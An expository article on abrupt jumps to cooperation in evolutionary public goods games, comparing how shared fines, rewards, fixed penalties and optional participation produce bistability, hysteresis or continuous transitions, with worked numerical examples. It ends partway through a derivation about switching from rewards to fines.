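# Abrupt jumps to cooperation in evolutionary games with institutional incentives

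## Public goods games, institutions and what counts as a jump

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies, or fixed ways of behaving, spread through a population when players copy those who earn more. Classical game theory instead works out what a rational player should choose. One of the standard evolutionary models is the public goods game, which describes a project, such as an irrigation canal or a shared pasture, that benefits everyone in a group, including those who do not contribute to it.

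Without another mechanism, the game usually ends with nobody contributing. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) lists the main remedies in the literature: repeated dealings between the same people, reputation, networks in which cooperators cluster, and institutions that punish those who do not contribute or reward those who do. In many of the models, a fine can rise a long way and change nothing, and then one more small increase takes the population from almost no cooperation to full cooperation. Physicists who study these models compare the jump with changes of state such as boiling, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

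### The game and its two versions

In a public goods game, each of n players may pay an amount c into a pot. The pot grows by a factor r, larger than 1, and all n players share the result equally, whether or not they paid. Players who pay are cooperators, and the rest are defectors.

Take n = 5, c = 1 and r = 3. If all five pay, the pot of 5 grows to 15 and each player gets 3 back, a net gain of 2. Now suppose one of them keeps the money. The pot of 4 grows to 12, everyone receives 2.4, and the defector comes out with 2.4 while the four cooperators come out with 1.4. Defecting has raised that player's income from 2 to 2.4. The advantage is the same 0.4 whatever the others do: a lone cooperator among four defectors pays 1, gets 0.6 back and ends 0.4 down, while the defectors gain 0.6 each for nothing. With k cooperators among the other four players, the payoffs are

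P_C = rc(k + 1)/n − c for a cooperator,

P_D = rck/n for a defector,

and the difference, c(1 − r/n), does not depend on k. It is the net cost of cooperating. As long as r lies between 1 and n, every player does better by defecting, and a group in which everyone follows that reasoning earns 0 each where it could have earned 2.

Many theoretical papers change one rule of the standard game. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012), in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, build their main model on an "others-only" game, in which each player's payment is multiplied by r and shared among the other n − 1 members. With five players, a payment of one coin and r = 3, each player nets 2 if all pay, as in the standard game. A single defector collects 3 from the other four and keeps the coin, so defecting gains 1. The net cost of cooperating is c, the amount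 paid, so no value of r removes the dilemma. In the standard game, which they call "self-returning", players also get back a share of their own payment, and the dilemma disappears once r exceeds n.

The choice matters a good deal in small groups but less in large ones, where r/n is close to zero and contributors get almost nothing back. An incentive has to outweigh the net cost of cooperating, and Sasaki and colleagues found that the critical incentives in the self-returning game are those of the others-only game multiplied by 1 − r/n. With five players and r = 3, that is a 60 per cent reduction. Critical fines from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

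### How strategies spread

The usual equation for copying is the replicator dynamics. As Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary game dynamics*, state it, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Let x be the share of players who cooperate, the cooperation level. With only two strategies the average payoff is xP_C + (1 − x)P_D, and the rule reduces to

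dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 because players change strategy only by copying someone who plays differently. The sign of the payoff difference determines whether cooperation grows or shrinks. In the self-returning example the difference is −0.4 at every x, so cooperation shrinks from any mixed starting point. It falls from 90 to 10 per cent in about 11 units of time, compared with about 4.4 in the others-only game.

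The equation assumes a very large, well-mixed population, meaning that groups form at random. It also cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, so if x is exactly 0 it stays 0, however attractive cooperation becomes. Modellers get round this by occasionally letting a few players pick a strategy at random, and most statements about which state a population "ends up in" implicitly depend on these random choices.

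Simulations follow individual players instead, often on a grid where each one deals only with a few neighbours. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, describe the standard procedure. The computer picks a player at random, picks one of that player's neighbours, works out both payoffs, and lets the player copy the neighbour with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(P_own − P_neighbour)/K]).

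This is the Fermi rule, named after a formula in physics, and K is the noise level. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) uses K = 0.5 for its grid. At that value, a player who earns 0.4 less than the neighbour copies with probability 0.69, and a player who earns 0.4 more mistakenly copies with probability 0.31. At K = 0.1 the first probability rises to 0.98. As K approaches zero, players only copy someone richer, and at very high K they copy with probability close to 0.5 whatever the payoffs.

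In a very large well-mixed population, the Fermi rule and the replicator dynamics lead to the same equilibria. The fraction of cooperators, x, changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times the difference between the two copying probabilities. This difference always has the same sign as the payoff difference, so noise affects the speed of change but not the equilibria. On a network, where players keep meeting the same neighbours, the two models no longer lead to the same equilibria.

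### Three ways of enforcing cooperation

The models differ in who enforces cooperation and who pays for it. In peer punishment, individual players do both. In the version that Perc and colleagues review, each punisher reduces every defector's payoff by β/(n − 1) and pays γ/(n − 1) per defector. In a group of five with one defector and four punishers, the defector loses β in total and each punisher pays γ/4. Punishers pay nothing when nobody defects.

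In pool punishment, some players pay γ into a fund before the game, and each defector in a group with at least one of these punishers loses β. Punishers pay γ even when there is no one to punish, so they always earn less than cooperators who leave the fund to others (second-order free-riders).

A central incentive comes from an authority outside the game, which has a budget of nI for a group of n players, where I is the budget per member. It spends this budget either on fining defectors or on rewarding cooperators. Sasaki and colleagues compare this authority with Hobbes's Leviathan. Players cannot choose whether it acts, and nobody can benefit from its protection without helping to fund it.

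That last feature also makes the central incentive the easiest case to analyse. There are only two strategies, so the single number x describes the whole population, and the replicator equation above determines how it changes. When punishers are a separate strategy, two populations with the same level of cooperation can evolve in opposite directions, depending on how many of the cooperators punish.

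### The curve of cooperation against the incentive

One graph illustrates most of the terms that researchers use for jumps. *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (Sasaki, 2013) plots it for the others-only game with n = 5, c = 1 and compulsory participation. The horizontal axis shows the control parameter, which is the quantity that someone varies from outside. Here it is the budget I, spent on fines, but elsewhere it may be the size of an individual fine or the factor r. The vertical axis shows the cooperation level x.

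The lines on the graph mark equilibria, the values of x at which the population stops changing. An equilibrium is stable (solid line) if the population returns to it after a small disturbance and unstable (dashed line) if the disturbance grows. Full defection, x = 0, is stable from I = 0 to I = 1. Full cooperation, x = 1, is stable from I = 0.2 onwards. Between I = 0.2 and I = 1, a dashed line of unstable equilibria slopes down from x = 1 to x = 0.

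In that middle range the system is bistable: the same fine allows two stable outcomes, and the starting fraction of cooperators determines which one the population reaches. The dashed line shows the tipping fraction, which Hofbauer and Sigmund call the "invasion barrier". At I = 0.5 it is about x = 0.52, so a population that starts with 50 per cent cooperators ends with none, while one that starts with 55 per cent reaches full cooperation.

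If the fine rises slowly in a population of defectors, with a few experimenters always present, nothing changes until the fine is just past 1. The bottom line (x = 0) then stops being stable and x jumps to 1. If the fine is lowered again, cooperation collapses only when the fine drops below 0.2. This difference between the two thresholds is called hysteresis.

The upward jump can happen before I reaches 1. At I = 0.9 the tipping fraction has fallen to 10 per cent, and a chance cluster of cooperators slightly larger than that is enough to start the climb. Full defection is then metastable, meaning that it can last a very long time but a large enough disturbance ends it. In *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, Hintze and Adami (2012) compare the situation in their own model of peer punishment with supercooled water, which stays liquid below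 its freezing point until something triggers freezing. In a small or noisy population, the value of I at which the jump occurs therefore depends partly on how long one waits.

### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

A transition is continuous if the long-run cooperation level passes through every intermediate value as the control parameter changes. It is discontinuous, or first-order, if the level skips some of those values. In the example above, spending the budget on rewards gives a continuous transition, with x rising steadily from 0 at I = 0.2 to 1 at I = 1, while spending the same budget on fines gives a discontinuous one.

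The long-run level of cooperation can jump without an institution. In the plain self-returning game with five players, the payoff difference changes sign at r = 5, so every mixture ends in full defection at r = 4.99 and in full cooperation at r = 5.01. There is no range of r in which both outcomes are stable, so this jump from 0 to 1 involves no bistability, tipping fraction or hysteresis. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) describes a jump that does involve bistability, also without an institution. In that game, the effect of each extra contribution depends on how many others contribute. The jump occurs when a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors meets an unstable equilibrium and vanishes, after which the population moves to full cooperation.

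A discontinuity is defined for an infinite population after unlimited time, and simulations can reach neither. Hintze and Adami call the transition at r = n first-order only in the limit of infinite population size and vanishing mutation. In finite populations they expect a slope that steepens as the population grows. Short simulations can also hide the jump. At r = 4.99 the net cost of cooperating is 0.002, and a population that starts half and half needs about 2,300 units of time before cooperation falls to 1 per cent. A simulation that stops after 500 units would show cooperation changing gradually around r = 5, where the theory predicts a jump.

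The opposite error, mistaking a steep continuous curve for a jump, is probably easier to make. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke studied the two-player relative of the public goods game on a grid and varied b, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator when mutual cooperation pays 1. At noise level K = 0.1, cooperation disappeared at b = 1.8472, and close to that point it shrank in proportion to (1.8472 − b)^0.56. Because the exponent is below 1, the slope grows without limit as b approaches the threshold. But cooperation still falls continuously to zero, and is about 13 times lower at a hundredth of the distance from the threshold. Their curve also has steps at lower values of b, 4/3 and 3/2, which sharpen as the noise falls. Someone who sampled b coarsely at low noise could easily mistake one of those steps for a discontinuity.

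The same game can also have different kinds of transition in different settings. The public goods game jumps at r = 5 in a well-mixed population, but on a grid, Perc and colleagues report two continuous transitions, one at r = 3.74, where cooperators first survive, and one at r = 5.49, where defectors die out. A single model can have both kinds. When Helbing and colleagues raised the fine in a grid model with punishing cooperators, at r = 3.8 and a punishment cost of 0.1, the punishers abruptly replaced the non-punishing cooperators. Defectors then declined gradually and disappeared at a fine of about 0.326.

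Network scientists call an abrupt transition "explosive", and such transitions usually come with bistability and hysteresis. *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games* (2026) applies the term to a game on a hypergraph, a network whose links can join three or more players. Runs with r rising and runs with r falling followed separate branches, and the loop between them did not shrink when the population went from 500 to 800 players, though that is a narrow range from which to infer anything about an infinite population. When every pair inside a linked group also had to have its own link, the loop narrowed but survived. The final states, which had split into a low and a high group without this requirement, spread over many intermediate levels. This case is harder to classify, and the paper describes it as neither an ordinary continuous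 transition nor a conventional first-order one.

A claim that a population jumps to cooperation therefore raises three questions. Does the jump come from the fine itself, the way the authority divides it, the network, or the rule by which players learn? How did the researchers identify it, and could a steep curve, a short run or a favourable starting point have produced the same result? How good is the evidence, particularly that such jumps happen among real players?

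## How a central fine produces a jump and a reward does not

In the model that Sasaki and colleagues built and Sasaki later analysed in more detail, the jump comes from how the authority divides its budget of nI for each group of n players. If it uses fines, it splits the budget equally among the defectors, so in a group of five, a lone defector loses 5I, while five defectors lose I each. If it uses rewards, it splits the same sum among the cooperators. The game is the others-only one, in which cooperating costs c net, and everyone has to play.

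Defecting saves a player c, so a fine deters defection only if it is larger than c. When everyone else in the group cooperates, a lone defector bears the whole budget, nI, so nI > c is enough. When everyone else defects, each defector bears only one nth of the budget, so the budget has to exceed nc. A budget between c and nc can therefore sustain cooperation in a group of cooperators but cannot start it in a group of defectors. With five players and c = 1, this range is a budget between 1 and 5 per group, or I between 0.2 and 1.

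Rewards have the same limits, c and nc, but go to cooperators instead of defectors. A budget between c and nc pays a lone cooperator more than cooperating costs, so cooperation can start when almost no one cooperates. The budget is too small to pay all n players that much, so cooperation stops growing before it reaches everyone.

### The payoff difference in a mixed population

Most groups contain both kinds of player, so the general result needs an average over groups. Take a player whose n − 1 partners include k cooperators. By defecting, this player becomes one of n − k defectors and loses nI/(n − k). When groups form at random and a share x of the population cooperates, the probability of meeting exactly k cooperators is

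(n − 1 choose k) x^k (1 − x)^(n−1−k).

The expected fine is the sum of the possible fines, each multiplied by its probability. Because (n − 1 choose k) × n/(n − k) equals (n choose k), the sum simplifies to I/(1 − x) times the probability that n randomly drawn players are not all cooperators:

I(1 − x^n)/(1 − x) = I(1 + x + x² + … + x^(n−1)).

Cooperators pay c and no fine, so the advantage of cooperating under fines is

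P_C − P_D = −c + I(1 + x + … + x^(n−1)).

Under rewards, a player who joins k other cooperators receives nI/(k + 1), and the same steps lead to

P_C − P_D = −c + I(1 + (1 − x) + … + (1 − x)^(n−1)).

The second expression is the first with 1 − x in place of x. Under fines, the sum in brackets rises from 1 in a population of defectors to n in a population of cooperators, while under rewards it falls from n to 1. In both cases the advantage of cooperating is negative at every x if I is below c/n and positive at every x if I is above c.

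For the self-returning game, the equations in *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation* (2019) contain the same sums, with the lower net cost c(n − r)/n in place of c. With five players and r = 3, the thresholds are 0.08 and 0.4.

At I = 0.5 in the others-only game, a defector is fined 0.5 if none of the other four players cooperates, then 0.63, 0.83, 1.25 and finally 2.5 as the number of cooperators among them rises to four. Defecting saves 1, so it pays when at most two of the other four cooperate. The rewards are the same amounts in reverse order, from 2.5 for a lone cooperator to 0.5 when everyone cooperates, so cooperating pays when at most one of the others does. When half the population cooperates, the expected fine is 0.97, slightly less than the 1 saved by defecting. When 55 per cent cooperate, it is 1.06, which is enough to make defecting unprofitable.

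### Why the same budget has opposite effects

Between the thresholds, the payoff difference is zero at exactly one mixture of cooperators and defectors. That mixture is an equilibrium under both schemes, but it is stable only if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

Under fines, if a few extra players start to cooperate, fewer defectors share the same total fine. Each defector loses more, so further players switch to cooperating. If a few players start to defect instead, the fine per defector falls and defection spreads. Either change grows, so the mixture is unstable and serves as the tipping fraction. Under rewards, extra cooperators reduce the payment each one receives, so some return to defecting and the population moves back to the mixture.

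For n = 5 and c = 1, the mixtures lie at these values:

| Budget per member, I | Tipping fraction under fines | Stable mixture under rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each row adds up to 1 because the two payoff differences mirror each other. At I = 0.5, rewards bring every mixed population to 48 per cent cooperation, whereas with fines no population stays near 52 per cent, and cooperation ends at either 0 or 100 per cent.

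As the reward budget grows, cooperation increases continuously. It increases fastest just past I = 0.2, where an extra 0.01 in the budget adds about 2.5 percentage points of cooperators. Under fines, an extra 0.01 normally changes the tipping fraction without changing anyone's behaviour.

Larger groups widen the range of fines in which both outcomes are stable. The upper threshold stays at c while the lower one, c/n, falls towards zero, so with 20 players the range runs from 0.05c to c. The tipping fraction comes close to 1 − I/c, because x^n is tiny except when nearly everyone cooperates. A small fine is enough to protect full cooperation in a large group, but only against small disturbances. Sasaki points out that just above c/n almost every mixed population still ends in full defection.

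### Round the loop

Suppose an authority slowly raises the fine I from zero in a population of defectors with r = 3, where a few players always try out cooperation. Until I reaches 1, the fine only makes everyone poorer. Each defector loses I, so the average payoff falls from 0 to −1 while cooperation stays near zero.

When I is just above 1, full defection is no longer stable, but cooperation spreads slowly at first. At I = 1.01, a population with 1 per cent cooperators takes about 60 units of time to reach 10 per cent. It then takes only about 9 more to reach 90 per cent, because each defector who switches to cooperation raises the fine on those who still defect. When everyone cooperates, the average payoff is 2 and the authority has nobody to fine.

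As I decreases, full cooperation survives until I falls below 0.2, when a lone defector loses less than 1. Both jumps on this loop are bistable jumps, in which one stable state disappears as the control parameter changes and the population moves to another that already existed.

Because of this loop, an authority in the public goods game that raises I to 1.01 and then cuts it to 0.25 gets a lasting benefit. The Volokh Conspiracy blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) summarises a similar result from a model by Beau Kilmer and Mark Kleiman, two researchers on drug and crime policy. In their model, a temporary increase in enforcement can permanently lower the violation rate if it tips the system from its high-violation state to its low-violation one. More enforcement capacity can also mean less punishment, since fewer people offend.

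The saving makes cooperation more vulnerable to shocks. At I = 0.25 the tipping fraction is 0.89, so cooperation collapses if a shock turns more than 11 per cent of the players into defectors. At I = 0.5 it takes a shock of 48 per cent. Small, frequent shocks also narrow the loop. If chance events occasionally switch 5 per cent of the players, the upward jump comes at about I = 0.95 and the collapse at about 0.22. Two further changes to the model have larger effects. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* adds steady mutation and finds up to four equilibria. Giving players the option to stay out of the game lets the population escape defection at a far smaller fine.

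### When the threshold belongs to the starting point

Many simulations do not raise the fine slowly. The researcher sets a starting level of cooperation, x0, runs the model at each value of the fine, and plots the final level of cooperation against the fine. The plot shows a sharp jump, and it is tempting to read the value at which it occurs as the critical fine. Under a shared fine, though, the jump comes where the tipping fraction equals x0. Setting the payoff difference to zero at x0 gives

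I = c(1 − x0)/(1 − x0^n).

With n = 5 and c = 1, the plot jumps at 0.90 if 10 per cent of the players cooperate at the start, at 0.52 if half do, and at 0.24 if 90 per cent do. Full defection and full cooperation are stable on both sides of each jump. The jump occurs where the tipping fraction crosses the starting fraction of cooperators, which changes which of the two states the population reaches. The model does predict this jump for a population with that starting point, but the jump's position is a poor guide to how large a fine another population would need.

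*Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons through Targeted Punishment* (2015) shows the effect in simulations of a related model, in which every cooperator in a population of 200 punishes every defector. Runs that start with all players cooperating end differently from other runs at the same settings. The paper attributes this to an unstable equilibrium. Populations that start above it reach full cooperation, while those that start below it can get stuck at a low level of cooperation. When punishment is strong enough, the low-cooperation state disappears and every starting point leads to cooperation.

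Averaging over random starting points hides the jump. Suppose a researcher draws x0 uniformly between 0 and 1 and reports the mean final cooperation over many runs. Under fines, a run ends in full cooperation if x0 exceeds the tipping fraction, so the mean rises smoothly with I across the whole range and is 0.48 at I = 0.5. Rewards produce exactly the same curve. But at I = 0.5, each individual run ends at 0 or 1 under fines and at 0.48 under rewards.

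### Fines and rewards of a fixed size

The bistable jump depends on the fine per defector growing as defectors become rarer, but real penalties often do not work that way. A parking fine, for example, is the same whether ten or a thousand drivers park illegally, as long as the wardens can keep up.

If each defector loses a fixed amount F, the advantage of cooperating in the others-only game is F − c at every level of cooperation. Every mixed population goes to full defection when F is below c and to full cooperation when F is above c. At F = c the two strategies earn the same in any mixture. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes this neutral case, in which every value of x is an equilibrium and none attracts or repels the population. The long-run level of cooperation therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at a single value of F, in a neutral step without bistability, a tipping fraction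 or hysteresis.

The jump at r = n in the plain self-returning game is also a neutral step, because the payoff difference, c(r/n − 1), is the same at every x. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes that the population drifts at random exactly at r = n.

A fixed reward per cooperator also produces a neutral step. Cooperation rises smoothly only when cooperators have to share the reward. Whether cooperation jumps or rises gradually therefore depends on how the incentive on each player changes as cooperation spreads, and the choice between punishing and rewarding matters only because it affects that change.

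Sasaki and colleagues connected the shared fine and the fixed fine with an idea from the study of predators, which need time to handle each prey. Similarly, an inspector who spends time on one offender has less left for the others. With a handling time h between 0 and 1, each of m defectors in a group expects to lose nI/(1 − h + hm). At h = 1 this is the shared fine, and at h = 0 it is the fixed fine, where each defector loses nI however many others defect. Numerically, they found that the bistable range shrinks as h falls and vanishes only at h = 0. The lower threshold stays at c/n because a lone defector always loses nI. The upper threshold, where all n players defect, is c(1 + h(n − 1))/n. With five players and c = 1, it falls from 1 at h = 1 to 0.6 at h = 0.5 and 0.28 at h = 0.1.

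So hysteresis should be the normal case wherever enforcers have limited time, and the neutral step an idealisation. Moving a group out of full defection takes the same total fine under both schemes. The fixed-fine threshold at h = 0 is I = 0.2, one fifth of the upper threshold for a shared fine, but I measures something different in each scheme. Under a fixed fine, five defectors each lose 5I, so the group loses 25I, which is 5 at the threshold. A shared budget at I = 1 also comes to 5. In both cases the authority must be able to take c from every player at once. The fixed-fine authority avoids the trap because its capacity grows with the number of offenders.

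Two other variants leave the bistable range intact. In one, the authority punishes only one defector, as an example. The expected fine is the same as before, because each defector's risk of being punished falls as the number of defectors rises. Sasaki and colleagues give the example of the old navy, where the slowest sailor risked a beating. In the other variant, the authority caps the fine on any one player. A cap above c moves neither threshold but raises the tipping fraction. At I = 0.5, a cap of 1.5 raises it from 0.52 to 0.58.

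### Chance in a finite population

In a finite population, a neutral step becomes a steep curve. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, studied N players who copy one another by the Fermi rule while an institution adds a fixed amount θ to each cooperator's payoff or takes it from each defector's. New strategies appear so rarely that the population is nearly always uniform. Let d be the net cost of cooperating, and β the strength of selection (1/K in the Fermi rule). If each unit that the institution spends changes a payoff by one unit, the long-run share of time that the population spends cooperating is

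1 / (1 + exp[−β(N − 1)(θ − d)]).

The formula is this simple because the payoff difference is the same however many players cooperate. In the self-returning game with n = 5, r = 3, c = 1, N = 100 and β = 1, the curve passes one half at θ = 0.424 and climbs from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of 0.044 in θ. With 1,000 players, it passes one half at θ = 0.402 and makes the same climb over a range of 0.0044. The curve is continuous at every finite N and approaches a step as N grows. With N = 100 and weaker selection (β = 0.1), the climb covers a range of 0.44, which is too gradual to call a jump.

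The phase transitions in that paper's figure titles concern the population's total payoff minus what the institution spends. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the incentive that maximises this total is either zero or close to the threshold at which cooperation takes over. In their examples, the best incentive is zero under weak selection and jumps to a value near the threshold as the strength of selection, β, increases. For punishment, they typically found a best fine above zero only when the benefit of cooperation was very large compared with its cost, and their example uses a benefit-to-cost ratio of 25. The best incentive can therefore jump even when the cooperation curve is smooth.

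Their calculation extends to a shared fine, where the exponent becomes β times the sum of the payoff differences over all possible numbers of cooperators. In a large population, the average of 1 + x + … + x^(n−1) over all x is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 2.28 for five players. So cooperation is the more common state in the very long run if I exceeds 1/2.28, or about 0.44, wherever the population started.

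This gives a shared fine a single threshold after all, but it matters only over extremely long times. With 100 players, β = 1 and I = 0.5, which is above 0.44, a lone cooperator among defectors has less than one chance in ten million of taking over the population. This chance shrinks exponentially as the population grows. Over any realistic length of time, the starting point decides the outcome, and the thresholds that matter are 0.2, 1 and the shifting tipping fraction between them.

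### Splitting the budget between fines and rewards

*Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* also covers the case where an authority splits its budget between rewards and fines. The payoff difference is then a weighted average of the two expressions above. With an even split, a single scheme can combine a gradual rise in cooperation with a jump.

With n = 5, a net cost of 1, no mutation and the budget split equally between rewards and fines, the total incentive on a player is 3I both when nobody cooperates and when everyone does. Rewards provide most of it in the first case and fines in the second. The incentive is weakest, at 1.94I, when half the population cooperates. When I is below 1/3, defection wins whatever the initial share of cooperators. As the authority raises I above 1/3, cooperation grows continuously from zero, reaching 13 per cent at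 I = 0.4 and 38 per cent at I = 0.5. At I = 0.516 it reaches 50 per cent, and the stable mixture meets an unstable one and both vanish. The population then jumps to full cooperation.

As I decreases, full cooperation lasts until I falls below 1/3, so the jump has hysteresis. The loop runs from 0.33 to 0.52, much narrower than the loop from 0.2 to 1 under fines alone, and the population can leave full defection at a third of the budget that fines alone require. Rewards work best when cooperators are rare and fines work best when defectors are rare, so an authority can do better still by switching from rewards to fines as cooperation spreads, the policy named in the title of *First carrot, then stick*.

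### Enforcement that destroys cooperation

A fine can also discourage cooperation. *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (Becchetti, Salustri and Solferino, 2026) models the informal truces of the First World War, in which opposing units on the Western Front avoided shooting at each other while their commanders tried to make them fight. In the model, units from the two sides meet at random, and each either keeps a truce or attacks. The commander imposes a penalty e on every unit that keeps a truce.

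The game differs from a public goods game because cooperation pays if the other side cooperates. Let R be the payoff when both sides keep the truce and V the payoff for attacking a unit that keeps it. Let P be the payoff when both attack and S the payoff for keeping a truce while under attack. The model assumes R > V and P > S, so each unit does best by doing what its opponent does. If a share x of the units keeps the truce, the advantage of keeping it is

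x(R − V) − (1 − x)(P − S) − e.

Take R = 4, V = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. The advantage is then 2x − 1 − e, and the tipping fraction is (1 + e)/2. Without enforcement, truces spread if more than half of the units keep them. That share must exceed 75 per cent at e = 0.5 and 95 per cent at e = 0.9. While e is below 1, a front at peace stays at peace, and the penalty seems to have no effect. When e exceeds R − V = 1, full truce is no longer stable and the front shifts to general fighting.

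Each truce-keeper faces the same penalty however many others keep the truce. Such a penalty produces a neutral step in the plain public goods game but a bistable jump here, because players already gain by doing what others do, and the penalty only moves the tipping fraction until it reaches 100 per cent.

Lowering the penalty does not reverse the collapse. Full conflict is stable for every e ≥ 0, because a unit that stops shooting alone gets 1 instead of 2 even without a penalty. To restore the truce, someone would have to reward each truce-keeping unit with more than 1, or more than half of the units would have to stop fighting at the same time after the penalty was removed. The authority in the public goods game can undo its jump by moving I back far enough, but the commander cannot, because e cannot be negative.

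One step in the derivation is less exact than the paper suggests. Each unit in the model keeps a truce with some probability, and the equation for the average assumes that these probabilities vary as much as possible, which is true only if every unit either always fights or never does. With less variation, the average changes more slowly, but the direction of change still depends only on the average and on e, so the threshold and the tipping fraction stay the same.

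The empirical evidence for the model is weaker than the mathematics. Becchetti and colleagues interpret the end of the Christmas Truce of 1914 as commanders raising e through disciplinary measures, the reassignment of units and new rules of engagement. They say this ended the truces rapidly, which is consistent with an abrupt loss of stability, but they leave calibrating the model against historical data to future work.

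They also let the commander choose e, starting from a front at peace. The commander gains from conflict, may enjoy control for its own sake, and bears a cost that rises with the square of e. Suppose the cost is e²/2, control brings no pleasure, and the payoffs are those above. Any penalty between 0 and 1 then has a cost but leaves the truce intact, so the commander chooses either no enforcement or a penalty just above 1, and prefers the penalty if the conflict is worth more than 0.5. Raising that value from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the front from complete peace to complete war.

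## Incentives that adapt and games that players may decline

When participation is compulsory and defectors share a fine, a population of defectors keeps defecting until the budget I reaches c, although a budget of c/n would sustain full cooperation once it existed. Letting players stay out of the game closes the gap between these two thresholds, and an authority that changes how it spends its budget as cooperation spreads narrows it. If enforcement takes time to respond to what players do, the jump to cooperation can become an oscillation.

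### The option to stay out

In Sasaki and colleagues' model, a player randomly selected for a group may decline to play and earn 0. Those who accept pay an entrance fee, and the game goes ahead if at least two accept. The authority's budget is I per participant, so the total budget shrinks when fewer people play. In their example, with n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and a fee of 0.5, each player earns 1.5 if everyone plays and cooperates, but loses 0.5 before any fine if everyone plays and defects.

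Without incentives, cooperation, defection and staying out replace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Defectors do better than cooperators because they save c. Once defection is widespread, those who stay out do better than those who play, so participation collapses. When almost everyone stays out, a few cooperators who find each other earn 1.5 while the rest earn 0, so cooperation spreads again until defectors exploit it. The replicator dynamics always lead back to the state in which nobody plays, and cooperation appears only in short bursts when a few players happen to try it.

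A fine above c/n stops the cycle at full cooperation. This state is stable because a cooperator who defects now loses more to the fine than they save, and one who drops out gives up 1.5. Full defection and full abstention are unstable, since defectors gain by leaving and abstainers gain by joining a group of cooperators. Rare random changes of strategy keep pushing the population out of abstention, and eventually one leads to full cooperation, where further small changes die out. In the example, the budget needed to escape from defection falls from 1 to 0.2.

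When I is just above 0.2, cooperation can take a long time to prevail. While most people stay out, the groups that do form usually have two members. At I = 0.25 their budget is only 0.5, too little to deter a defector who saves 1. Only a full group of five, with a budget of 1.25, can deter one. Defectors therefore spread while participation recovers. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population of abstainers starts to play at I = 0.25. Integrating the replicator equations shows that full cooperation follows directly only if fewer than about 2 per cent of these newcomers defect. Otherwise cooperation rises briefly, defectors take over, everyone stops playing and the process starts again. Sasaki and colleagues describe such "violent oscillations" before cooperation prevails.

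Larger fines make the escape much easier. In a group of two, a defector pays I if the partner also defects and 2I if the partner cooperates. If a share f of the newcomers cooperates, the expected fine is (1 + f)I, so cooperation grows from the start if f exceeds c/I − 1. This threshold is two thirds at I = 0.6 and 43 per cent at I = 0.7.

The option to stay out therefore moves the jump but does not remove it. Below I = 0.2 the population mostly abstains, and above it the long-run state is full cooperation. Sasaki's later analysis shows that cooperation wins above this threshold however small the share of starting points that lead to it in the compulsory game. In a large compulsory population, chance alone favours cooperation only above I = 0.44. With the option to stay out, the upward and downward thresholds coincide, so hysteresis disappears in the long run. An authority that raises the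 fine quickly may still see hysteresis, because I can pass 0.2 well before the newcomers needed for the jump arrive.

The gain in welfare is large. Just above I = 0.2, everyone earns 1.5 and nobody pays a fine, whereas each player in a population of defectors loses 0.7 in the compulsory game with the same fee and fine. Sasaki and colleagues also let the entrance fee cover the incentive budget, which made little difference unless the fee became very large. The result also held when players got back a share of their own contribution, when the authority punished only one defector as an example, and when it capped individual fines.

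The main limitation is the assumption that people who stay out receive nothing from the public good and suffer no harm from its absence. This fits the examples Sasaki and colleagues give, such as commercial contracts, medieval guilds and private clubs, but not clean air or a stable climate, which people cannot decline.

### Why rewards gain little from the same option

With shared rewards between c/n and c, the population settles at a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors even when everyone must play. It does not get stuck with everyone defecting, so the option to stay out can only make people leave this mixture.

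Players leave when the mixture contains too few cooperators. Defectors receive no reward, so they earn rcx minus the fee when a share x of the population cooperates. In the mixture, cooperators earn the same. Staying out is therefore better if x is below the fee divided by rc, which is 1/6 in the example. The share of cooperators in the mixture reaches 1/6 at I = 0.28. When I is between 0.2 and 0.28, compulsory participation sustains a few cooperators but everyone loses, while under voluntary participation everyone abstains and earns 0.

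When players may decline to take part, the long-run level of cooperation jumps from 0 to 17 per cent at I = 0.28, whereas in the compulsory game it rises continuously from zero. Above I = 0.28, cooperation follows the same curve in both games, and full cooperation still requires I = 1.

### Rewards first, fines later

Even if players cannot leave the game, the authority can change how it spends its budget. *First carrot, then stick* analyses an authority that observes the share of cooperators, x, and chooses what fraction w of its budget to spend on rewards, with the rest going on fines. The payoff difference between cooperating and defecting is linear in w, so the best choice at any x is to spend the whole budget on either rewards or fines.

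The right extreme depends on which incentive is larger. Suppose each unit of budget changes a payoff by a for rewards and by b for fines. Rewards are better as long as

a(1 + (1 − x) + … + (1 − x)^(n−1)) > b(1 + x + … + x^(n−1)).

The left side falls and the right side grows as x rises, so there is a single switching point. Neither I nor r appears in the condition, so the authority can apply the rule without knowing the value of the public good. If a = b, the switch comes at x = 1/2. If fines are 1.5 times as effective as rewards, the switch for a group of five should come at about x = 0.38.

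Now take a = b and the others-only game. The incentive is nI at both extremes and weakest at the switching point, where it equals

I(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/2^(n−1)) = I(2 − 2^(1−n)).

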